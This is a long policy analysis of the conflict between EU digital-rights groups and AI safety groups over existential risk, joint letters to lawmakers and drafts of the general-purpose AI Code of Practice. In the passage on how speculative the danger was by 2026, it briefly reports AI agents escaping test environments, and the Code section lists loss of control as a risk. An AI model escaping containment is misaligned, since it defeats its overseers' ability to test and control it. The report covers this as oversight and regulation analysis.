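The paper's example is a 1% chance of an event that affects "virtually infinite future generations". Multiplying the probability by the number of people affected gives a result that outweighs any present concern. The expected loss is large even without future generations, because 1% of the roughly 8 billion people alive now is 80 million expected deaths. This is an average of a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. A rule that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives on average.

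The table shows how the figure changes with the probability. The last column adds 1,000 future generations of 8 billion people each, an arbitrary number chosen for illustration.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss with 1,000 future generations added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 800 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 8 million |
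| 1 in a billion | 8 | 8,000 |

If the chance of extinction is 1 in 100, someone with no interest in the far future can still rank it near the top of their priorities. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the case for prioritising it depends entirely on future generations, and counting more of them can make the total expected loss as large as anyone likes. AlgorithmWatch's objection is a good one when the chance is 1 in a billion, but its example is a risk with a chance closer to 1 in 100.

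This also undermines much of the claim about dialogue. Someone can drop longtermism and still rank extinction first, so defeating longtermism would not settle the argument. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 essay on the website of the Imagining the Digital Future Center, ranks extinction above everything else on the ground that no other effort matters if humanity is gone. The ranking AlgorithmWatch objects to therefore exists, but it does not depend on the formula.

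The first part of the critique that still stands is its objection to the 1% figure, which nobody has measured. Loi and colleagues quote Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who say there is "no reference class" for existential risk from AI, meaning no set of similar past events from which to work out a rate. One researcher they cite put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5% by 2070 and called such estimates highly unstable.

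The claim that expected utility theory ideally works with objective probabilities goes too far. Leonard Savage built a standard version of the theory on personal probabilities in 1954. Ignorance about a risk also doesn't justify treating its probability as zero. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should act as if it were about 5%. The weakness of this approach is that other people, with no more evidence, can start from 0.0001% and get a completely different answer, and no observation so far will make them agree.

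The objection from rights also stands. Many philosophers treat rights as side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person even when the total benefit would be larger. A government can't justify jailing people without trial by showing that the benefits outweighed the harms. Rights therefore limit what governments may do in the name of safety, and the objection could apply to the customer checks the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 if developers ended up spying on users. It has much less bearing on how a parliament should divide its time, and testing a model for dangerous abilities violates nobody's rights.

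### Existential risk as an industry strategy

AlgorithmWatch's second criticism concerns motive. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, starts with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a new tactic, which is to exaggerate future danger so that present harm looks small and only they seem able to control what they have made.

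He points out that the Commission's 2021 documents on AI risks did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the May statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He writes that the executives may have agreed on the story in a secret meeting, but "more likely" they saw that it worked and kept telling it.

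He offers a motive and a sequence of events, but no document in which an executive describes the plan. He also attributes the pause letter to executives such as Elon Musk, without mentioning the institute that published it. The heads of the leading labs did not sign the letter.

The lobbying record in Brussels does not fit the theory well. When companies tried to weaken the rules on general-purpose models in 2023, they talked about competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) describes an open letter from 150 European companies warning that the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness. It also describes how Cédric O, a former French minister working for the AI company Mistral, helped turn the French government against the rules. The Future of Life Institute took the other side. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* called an exemption for foundation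 models "a dangerous misstep" and voluntary codes a weak substitute for law. According to a summary by NEWS.am, Politico had found in 2022 that Google and Microsoft were on the losing side of the institute's arguments.

Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who was the Act's main drafter, says the alarm led to more regulation. He told a Swiss newspaper that ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios", as Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports. He thinks the result was bad law, so he has no reason to flatter the safety groups. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen pushed to water down the Act a few months after her speech. But it was the French, German and Italian governments that tried to do so that autumn, and the Commission proposed its own delay two years later, in November 2025.

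The charge is more convincing in a weaker form, that company heads can profit from talk of AI catastrophe without having planned to. A product that might end civilisation sounds powerful. Thorburn and colleagues (2023) say in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* that such talk attracts staff and investment and shapes regulation in the companies' favour, and that sincere campaigners can help the companies by accident.

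### Replies from the safety side

Safety groups have published far less about rights groups than rights groups have about them. None of the Brussels safety groups seems to have attacked EDRi, Access Now or AlgorithmWatch by name, and the Future of Life Institute's 2022 paper cited BEUC and AlgorithmWatch with approval. The safety groups were newcomers who needed allies, which may partly explain their restraint.

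When catastrophic-risk groups do answer, they mostly say that both dangers are real. Charlotte Siegmann, co-founder of KIRA, conceded in The Decoder in 2023 that talk of AI ending humanity "can feel like science fiction", but listed reasons to worry anyway, including abuse, competition and carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2024) answered the charge of serving industry a year after its letter, writing that AI developers had shown they were mainly committed to speed, and that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside" by lawmakers.

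The sharper criticism comes from academics and forums. Thorburn and colleagues collected the complaints each camp makes about the other. People worried about uncontrollable AI say that critics dismiss the possibility without a sound argument and insult them by calling their concern fearmongering, a fetish or a religion. They resent the claim that this concern is rooted in eugenics, which they say lumps distinct ideas together. Some compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Thorburn and colleagues present these complaints as a caricature that people should resist. They withheld several references to protect individuals, so their list shows what was said but not how many people said it.

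A more substantial criticism is *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The title sums up the risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. To dismiss the danger, the editors would have needed to argue that it was extremely unlikely, which is a much stronger claim than calling it speculative.

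One complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum is that campaigners against present harms illustrate them with an anecdote or two and rarely estimate their size. Access Now's 2023 explainer, for example, lists four kinds of harm and gives no number of victims for any of them. The campaigners have a partial excuse, because authorities often keep the AI systems involved secret. The public register of impact assessments that rights groups requested in 2021 would have made the harms easier to count.

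### Does existential risk distract from present harm?

Nearly everyone on the rights side says that discussion of existential risk draws attention away from present harm, but few people have checked whether it does. One person who did, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp, posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023, covering five kinds of evidence.

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023, written when talk of extinction was at its height, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November points the other way: three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
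- **Searches.** In Google data from January 2022 onwards, a rise in searches about existential risk went with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
- **Followers.** Well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it.
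- **Grants.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $0.57 million over five years in 2021.
- **Climate change.** Concern about distant climate damage doesn't seem to have pushed air pollution aside, though the author is unsure of the comparison.

This evidence is fairly weak, by the post's own account. The statistical model used for the search data assumes that no other factor influenced both kinds of search, which is surely false. Only months had passed since the letters, and foundations plan their grants long in advance. Most of the evidence is American, and none of it covers Brussels.

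Hoes and Gilardi (2025) give firmer evidence about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read five news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in the first experiment, of causing immediate harm.

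In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Across the experiments, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the distraction claim as refuted, but objects that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

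Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public think after reading a few headlines, so their study does not refute the rights groups' distraction claim, which is mainly about lawmakers' time and funders' money and is harder to test. The November 2023 dispute over general-purpose models took up time that negotiators might otherwise have spent on policing and migration, so some crowding out is plausible. But France, Germany and Italy caused the dispute, and the rights groups still got their impact assessment out of the same negotiations. On present evidence, the distraction claim is unproven for Brussels and probably false for public opinion.

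### How speculative the danger was by late 2026

It was fair to call concerns about existential risk "speculative" in 2023, and academics kept doing so. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the literature on existential risk and concluded that its speculative tendencies hinder the regulation of actual harms. They want researchers to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how people build AI into institutions.

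Part of the danger that Joep Meindertsma described in 2023 is no longer speculative. Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, was lobbying the EU for a moratorium when Khatsenkova (2023) interviewed him that June for *Could AI lead us to extinction?* His greatest fear was that AI would learn to find unknown security holes in software. He also saw a real chance that someone would build a superintelligent machine within a couple of months.

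In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from public release because it could find and exploit critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. According to an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia, Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that the model was better at attacking computer systems than any it had tested before. By that autumn the Commission was asking Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments.

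Access Now was right in 2023 that GPT-4 would not seize power. In 2024 it claimed, without argument, that such risks "will never materialize", which was a forecast about every future system. Large-scale misuse is now a practical problem for regulators, and AlgorithmWatch had already accepted tests for it in a footnote. The risk of extinction is still a matter of judgement, because a model's ability to break into computers makes a catastrophe easier to imagine but does not establish whether the chance of one is 5% or 0.005%.

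Some campaigners still claim more certainty than the evidence supports. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, a speaker told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that eight out of ten top AI researchers are convinced that AGI will lead to a loss of control. In the survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome like extinction. The speaker also compared the risk from AI with that of a nuclear meltdown, which they put at one in ten million. Engineers can base such a figure on decades of data about pumps and valves, but no equivalent data exist for AI, so the comparison has the false precision AlgorithmWatch complained about.

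### Proposals for reconciling the two sides

Thorburn and colleagues think the main disagreement is over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that most other disputes follow from it. They recommend meetings between the camps, like the informal sessions at academic conferences in 2023. They also report that some people on the ethics side want, as a condition, those who talk about extinction to admit that such talk benefits technology companies, whether or not they are right about the danger. The Future of Life Institute could easily meet this condition, since it already accuses the companies of putting speed first.

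Others propose setting aside the philosophical disagreements and agreeing on policies. In Time magazine in 2023, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued from the safety side for independent audits of AI labs, human oversight of critical decisions and enforceable standards. They wrote that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that escape human control. This is the most practical of the proposals because both sides in Brussels were already asking for much of it, but it leaves open what a regulator with a small staff should inspect first.

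*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people. The researchers, one of whom works at the Centre for Future Generations, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This is unusual self-criticism from a think tank that has worked on advanced AI, and following the paper's advice would lead safety campaigners to talk about many of the harms that rights groups work on. Rights groups may not welcome this, because if safety campaigners talk about present harms only because they poll better, the priorities AlgorithmWatch objects to will not have changed.

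## Joint letters and who signed them

Rights groups and safety groups signed letters together before anyone proposed reconciling the two sides. Between November 2021 and November 2026, civil-society organisations sent EU lawmakers at least 14 joint letters and statements on AI and data rules. The Future of Life Institute signed at least three of them alongside rights groups, the last in November 2023.

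The table covers the main joint letters, plus the institute's own pause letter. The fifth column tracks five rights groups (EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, BEUC and ECNL). "Unclear" means that only some of the names are confirmed.

| Date | Demand | Who drafted or ran it | Signatories | Main rights groups | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2021 | More bans, impact assessments and redress | EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and seven others | 115 | All but BEUC | Future of Life Institute |
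| 17 Oct 2022 | Rights protections in the Council's text | Not stated | 10 | All but BEUC | None |
| 25 Oct 2022 | Binding duties for general-purpose developers | Future of Life Institute | 10 | EDRi, Access Now, ECNL | Future of Life Institute; also The Future Society |
| March 2023 | Six-month pause on the largest models | Future of Life Institute | Over 30,000 people | Individuals only | Individuals only |
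| 12 July 2023 | More bans, impact assessments, no Article 6 filter | EDRi and 12 others | 150 | All but BEUC | None |
| Late Nov 2023 | Impact assessments; no voluntary codes for general-purpose AI | Avaaz | 12 | None of the five | Future of Life Institute |
| March 2025 | Mandatory rights and child protection in the Code of Practice | 5Rights and others | Over 15 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 7 April 2025 | New liability rules for AI | BEUC and others | 6 | BEUC, ECNL | None |
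| 9 July 2025 | No delay to the AI Act | Not stated | 43 organisations, 9 people | All five | None; The Future Society signed |
| 13 Nov 2025 | No reopening of the AI Act or data laws | Not stated | 127 | EDRi and ECNL at least | Unclear |
| 15 April 2026 | Reject the Digital Omnibus on AI | Not stated | 41 | All but BEUC | None |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Keep data-protection rules | A broad coalition | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

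### Counting the names

Sources differ on how many organisations signed the November 2021 statement. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115, but the statement's own text gives 114. The copy that Amnesty International published includes a Spanish research group, DIMMONS, which is missing from AlgorithmWatch's list. By October 2022, ten rights groups were citing 123 in Fair Trials' *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), probably because more organisations had joined after the launch.

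The trilogue statement of July 2023 has 150 numbered entries, according to Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023), but these cover at most 147 organisations because three are listed twice. ECNL is listed as both a drafter and a signatory, and the German association D64 and the Brazilian group Data Privacy Brasil each appear twice in a row.

Networks distort the signatory totals more than clerical errors do. EDRi, its member Access Now and its affiliate ECNL signed separately on six of the eight letters to lawmakers that have complete signatory lists. Signatories also contributed very different amounts of work. Thirteen organisations drafted the 2023 statement, while the others had, at most, to read it and agree. Eight of those thirteen had also drafted the 2021 statement, so a fairly small and stable group wrote both of the coalition's major texts.

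### The 2021 statement as an alliance

EDRi coordinated the November 2021 statement, according to Computer Weekly. Its drafters included digital-rights groups, the criminal-justice organisation Fair Trials, PICUM (a network for undocumented migrants), the European Disability Forum, and ANEC, which represents consumers when technical standards are written. Other signatories included a British union of app drivers and couriers, the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, and a European sex workers' alliance. The Future of Life Institute, listed 58th, was the only safety group to sign.

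By signing, the institute formally endorsed a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places, a ban on emotion recognition, and an impact assessment by every user of a high-risk system. It asked for none of these in its trilogue paper 20 months later. It also signed up to removing the harm condition from the ban on manipulative AI, although it accepted that condition in its own papers.

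Organisations can reasonably sign a long statement because they support its general direction, and every signatory would have written some part of a text with nine goals and dozens of sub-clauses differently. The institute's signature is therefore poor evidence of its view on any particular clause, including the one on facial recognition.

The institute did not sign the July 2023 statement. This is weak evidence of a falling-out, because only about 60 of the 115 organisations that signed in 2021 signed again in 2023. Those that dropped out include the Chaos Computer Club and Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance. Neither is likely to have become more favourable to facial recognition in the meantime, so they may have had ordinary reasons for not signing. A falling-out is still possible, since the pause letter had come out in March and Access Now had called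 existential risk "sci-fi speculation" in May.

### The October 2022 letter on general-purpose AI

The closest cooperation came in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. On 17 October ten rights groups wrote to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, about bans, redress and police exemptions, without mentioning general-purpose AI. Eight days later, ten organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament only about general-purpose AI. Six groups signed both letters: EDRi, Access Now, ECNL, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Polish group Panoptykon and the Greek group Homo Digitalis. The other four signatories of the second letter were the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and two more digital-rights groups.

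In the Future of Life Institute's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), the signatories wanted developers of general-purpose AI to meet all the requirements that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, documentation, and tests of accuracy and robustness. These duties would apply however the developer made its system available.

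They argued that responsibility for a fault should fall on the company that can fix it. A handful of rich companies build these systems, and a single system can underlie several hundred products, all of which inherit its faults. A small firm that builds a chatbot on top cannot inspect the training data or change how the model behaves, so making that firm responsible would leave the fault in place. The firm would still be responsible for whatever depends on the particular use, such as human oversight.

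The Future of Life Institute almost certainly wrote the first draft of the letter. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) names the institute as the publisher, and the first footnote cites a paper co-written by the institute's Risto Uuk. Most of the letter's examples of harm also appear in the institute's paper of May 2022. But the letter doesn't mention extinction, weapons or loss of control, and it ends with the danger of "manipulative, biased or discriminatory systems". Any rights group could have signed it without accepting a claim about the far future.

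Some rights groups had taken up this subject before 2023. Three leading members of the coalition signed this safety group's letter, which asked for much stricter duties, more than eight months before the coalition as a whole added the subject to its demands in July 2023. AlgorithmWatch did not sign, although it had signed the letter to the Czech government the week before.

This is the one clear case of a safety group collecting organisations' signatures for its own letter, so it is also the only fair test of whether rights groups would sign one. The pause letter's signatories named in ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* are individuals, such as Elon Musk, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Individuals also signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. If EDRi had refused to sign either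 one, the list of signatories would not show it.

### The Avaaz letter

In November 2023 the petition network Avaaz combined one demand from digital-rights organisations with one from catastrophic-risk groups in a joint letter, *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. The letter is undated, but its signatories wrote that leaders would decide "in two weeks", and Euronews (2023) reported that the final negotiation was due on 6 December. That places the letter around 22 November, when France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for the largest models.

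The signatories asked negotiators to keep Parliament's version of the fundamental rights impact assessment, which covered both state and private users of high-risk systems, and not to accept voluntary codes as sufficient regulation of general-purpose AI. They argued that the problems of general-purpose models strengthen the case for impact assessments. An assessment looks at one actual use of the AI, which they considered more concrete to test, and the organisation using it would have to consult the people affected. They opposed relying on voluntary codes because, they said, social media platforms had changed their services only once the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, obliged them to.

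Twelve organisations signed the November joint letter supporting impact assessments. They included the Future of Life Institute, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (known as Liberties), which is a European network of civil-liberties groups, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates business lobbying. By signing, the institute again backed impact assessments, which it had left out of its own trilogue paper in July. Avaaz added a petition with nearly 240,000 names and a poll in which 89% of the small Spanish firms surveyed, all of which developed or used AI, supported the assessments. The poll result deserves some discount because Avaaz is a campaign group and the question was friendly to its position.

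EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, BEUC and ECNL did not sign, though four of them had been making the first demand for two years. At least five of the twelve signatories, including Liberties and Avaaz itself, had signed the coalition's statement in July, so the two sets of organisations overlapped. The coalition was focused on police use of AI. On 8 December, as the negotiation dragged on, 70 groups and 34 experts urged lawmakers to reject "dangerous and discriminatory police AI", according to Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023).

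Other campaigners were writing about the models at the same time. Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, sent the French, German and Italian leaders a letter dated 26 November and signed by AI experts. Amnesty International told the same three governments that month to stop holding up the negotiations, but its concerns were surveillance and policing. The institute wanted them to drop their exemption for foundation models. All three were criticising the same governments and might have done so together. They may have acted separately only because events moved so quickly in those weeks.

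### Liability, and other letters from one side

Safety groups did not sign the letters on issues that only the rights groups campaign on. Four of the five demands in the first part of the letter to the Czech government concern what happens to people when an authority or company uses AI on them. In September 2023 more than 60 organisations asked for impact assessments for all high-risk systems and for the Act to cover national security, according to Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators*.

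The absence from the letter on liability is more surprising. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Its stated reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Euronews (2025). On 7 April BEUC and five other organisations asked the Commission to start work on a replacement immediately. BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) lists the others as the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, ECNL, CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla.

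CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) is mostly about proof. Someone refused insurance by a discriminatory system has to show that this particular system caused the harm, which is close to impossible for an outsider. The signatories therefore wanted liability without fault, so that victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. They also pointed out that the EU's revised law on defective products does not let victims sue the bank, insurer or public body that used the AI, and does not cover harms such as discrimination.

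The signatories argued that a single European liability regime would fit the Commission's wish for simpler rules, because it would replace 27 national regimes and cost a company nothing until its product hurt somebody.

Liability should also interest safety groups, because a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. A law can create that reason even if people disagree about how likely the disaster is. Yet the letter has only six signatories, all close to consumer protection or digital rights, and its examples are insurance and welfare. BEUC may simply have asked a few regular partners to sign.

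### Letters against delaying the Act

The signatories of the letters against weakening the Act change from one letter to the next, and the July 2025 letter has the widest range of any in the table. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) lists 43 organisations, including all five main rights groups and The Future Society, along with nine individuals, mostly legal academics. They opposed a "stop the clock" on the Act, an idea then circulating among governments. They objected that companies were asking for a pause because technical standards were late, when industry itself was mainly responsible for the delay. They also complained that the Commission had still not set up the Advisory Forum, through which the Act gives civil society a formal say, a year after more than 30 organisations had sent recommendations on it.

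The Future Society is the closest to a safety group on that list, and timing may explain its interest. The letter is dated 9 July, the day before the Commission published the Code of Practice and about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. A pause then could have delayed those duties too. The Future of Life Institute did not sign. The letter repeated complaints that industry had too much influence over the Code, which may have deterred anyone who wanted the Code finished. There is no direct evidence that this was the institute's reason.

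In November 2025, six days before the Commission proposed its amendments, a larger coalition called for an immediate halt to any reopening of the AI Act or the EU's privacy laws. EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard won protections for digital human rights* (2025) sets out the demands, and Amnesty International's *Joint statement* counts 127 signatories.

EDRi published a blunter letter on 15 April 2026, in which 41 signatories asked lawmakers to reject the Digital Omnibus on AI altogether. They complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment for it. Their detailed objections concerned the register of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules, the power of rights authorities to get documents from companies, and weaker rules for medical AI. These all belong to the half of the Act that regulates uses. The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models,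 so safety groups had little at stake.

That explanation fits The Future Society's absence, but the other absences are a reason for caution. Only 20 of the 43 organisations that signed in July 2025 signed again in April 2026. BEUC, CDT Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Disability Forum did not, though they had plenty at stake. Some may have preferred to improve the amendment, since outright rejection was never likely. Others may have been writing their own letters.

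Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), nine organisations, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ECNL, asked Parliament and the governments to reject it. The fall from 127 names to nine in six months more likely reflects the short time for collecting names and a demand that left no room for compromise than a collapse of the coalition. Parliament passed the amendment in June by a large majority. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry still found the deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

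The appeal of 19 November 2026 belongs only partly to this series, because the delay to the AI Act was already law and the appeal concerns the other half of the Commission's package, on data (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). LDH, the French Human Rights League, signed alongside consumer associations, trade unions, academics and companies. The signatories object to weaker protection of personal data and confidential communications, and call the "race for data for AI" a pretext for loosening the rules. A month earlier, the governments had agreed a position that would allow more personal data to be used for AI training, according to Rudl's *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

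### What a signature shows

Across these letters, digital-rights and safety groups have both signed calls for binding duties on general-purpose AI developers twice, in October 2022 and November 2023, and for impact assessments twice, in 2021 and 2023. Both signed against delay only if The Future Society counts as a safety group. No safety group is confirmed to have signed a demand about policing, migration or liability after 2021. Individuals signed the letters about a pause or extinction, which had no signatory list for organisations.

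The eight letters to lawmakers with complete lists allow a crude count of how often each organisation signed.

| Organisation | Letters signed, out of eight |
|---|---|
| ECNL | 7 |
| EDRi | 6 |
| Access Now | 6 |
| AlgorithmWatch | 5 |
| Future of Life Institute | 3 |
| BEUC | 2 |
| The Future Society | 2 |

BEUC appears on fewer of these lists than the Future of Life Institute, but that does not mean it is further from the rights groups. BEUC is a large federation with its own lobbyists and often writes to the Commission under its own name, so arguments based on a missing signature are unreliable.

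The lists of signatories don't show why an organisation is missing, and none of the letters records who was invited or who declined. A federation may have to consult its members before it signs, while the director of a small institute can agree the same day. For a letter like the one of 8 December 2023, written while the negotiators were still meeting, a slow procedure would be enough to keep a sympathetic organisation off the list.

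An organisation's signature on a joint letter shows little commitment, because signing doesn't require it to spend money, change its priorities or meet an official about the subject. The length of the list therefore reflects how many organisations found the text acceptable at the time and how hard someone worked to contact them.

A joint letter with few signatories is usually better evidence of cooperation than one with many. An organisation that is one of 10 signatories has probably read the text and may have argued over the wording, and readers will hold it responsible for the result. The October 2022 letter is therefore a stronger sign of cooperation than the 2021 statement, where the institute was one of 115 signatories. Drafting requires more commitment than signing, since it takes weeks of staff time and compromise. No safety group was among the ten drafters of the 2021 statement or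 the thirteen drafters of the 2023 statement.

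## The drafts of the Code of Practice on general-purpose AI

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models left a fuller record than the joint letters because its drafters published three drafts before the final text and explained some of their changes. They and the rights groups disagreed mainly over which dangers the makers of the most capable models must always assess. The third draft dropped large-scale discrimination, which rights groups have campaigned on for years, from the list of these dangers after the first two had included it.

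### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ICAEW's *European Commission unveils AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports more than 1,400 contributors by the end.

The AI Office picked 13 outside experts, partly for their independence from financial interests, to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern nearly every provider. The other three dealt only with models that pose systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, chaired the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired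 the one on governance.

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, which came out on 14 November 2024, and four weeks over Christmas and New Year for the second. They sent 354 written comments on the first draft (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024) and 336 on the second. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, with comments due on 30 March. The chairs also held separate workshops for model companies, and one for civil-society organisations on 24 March. They were supposed to finish by 2 May but published the final Code on 10 July.

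The drafts show exactly what changed, but seldom whether a company, a government or a campaign group asked for it, because the chairs often attributed changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholder.

### Discrimination in the four versions

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies that signed would have to treat all six as systemic risks and could add others, such as large-scale surveillance. The chairs asked participants which risks to add, and how the list should deal with AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

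The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) split the risks into two lists. The main list had five, because the chairs had merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". Companies had to consider the second list, "additional risks for consideration", only when they looked for further systemic risks. It covered major accidents, privacy, surveillance, the two kinds of abusive sexual image, and any other large-scale harm to fundamental rights.

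The chairs kept discrimination on the main list but narrowed its definition to a model's own tendency to discriminate, for example when many organisations use the model to make important decisions about people. The definition excluded deliberate misuse. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, write that this draft labelled large-scale discrimination as optional, but the draft's text contradicts this.

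In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs cut the main list of risks to cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", where it appeared only as "risk to non-discrimination".

Critics called these other risks optional, and the chairs described them in a note as risks that providers "may choose to assess". The measure itself was a little stricter, since companies "shall" also assess any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the chairs had just removed discrimination from the list, explaining that they were limiting it to risks of that kind, so a company's lawyers could easily conclude that the company had no duty to assess discrimination.

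For each of the four risks on the main list, companies had to define tiers of risk and say which tier was unacceptable. They also had to do their best to measure the risk in numbers. Tiers were optional for every other risk.

| Version | Risks that companies must always treat as systemic | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the only list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | On the main list, without deliberate misuse |
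| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | In an appendix; assessed only if specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Part of fundamental rights, a type of risk that companies must examine |

### The chairs' reasons

The chairs wrote beneath the shorter list that they had limited it to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They called the dropped risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the EU's data-protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms.

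The argument behind this is that rights violations mostly happen further down the supply chain, when someone uses a model for a particular purpose. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on how the employer sets it up, and the model's developer may never hear of that employer. The rights coalition made a similar point in 2021, when it told the Commission that risk depends on who uses a system and where.

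The drafters also had a practical reason. In an explainer on the third draft, they wrote that they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using", according to *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the joint letter against the draft. Those frameworks concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The argument has some merit, because the Code is voluntary and would have had little effect if no company signed it.

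Some critics thought the real reason was fear of losing out on AI. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that a participant in the 24 March workshop spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so the remark may not have come from a chair.

### Which reading the Act supports

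The chairs and their critics disagreed over how to read Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which defines systemic risk. The chairs relied on its words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and their critics relied on its words about reach and fundamental rights.

The critics' broadest claim, made by Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, is that systemic risks can result simply from the large-scale adoption of models. The wording of the article goes against this, because reach is only one of the things that can make the impact significant, while every systemic risk must be linked to capabilities.

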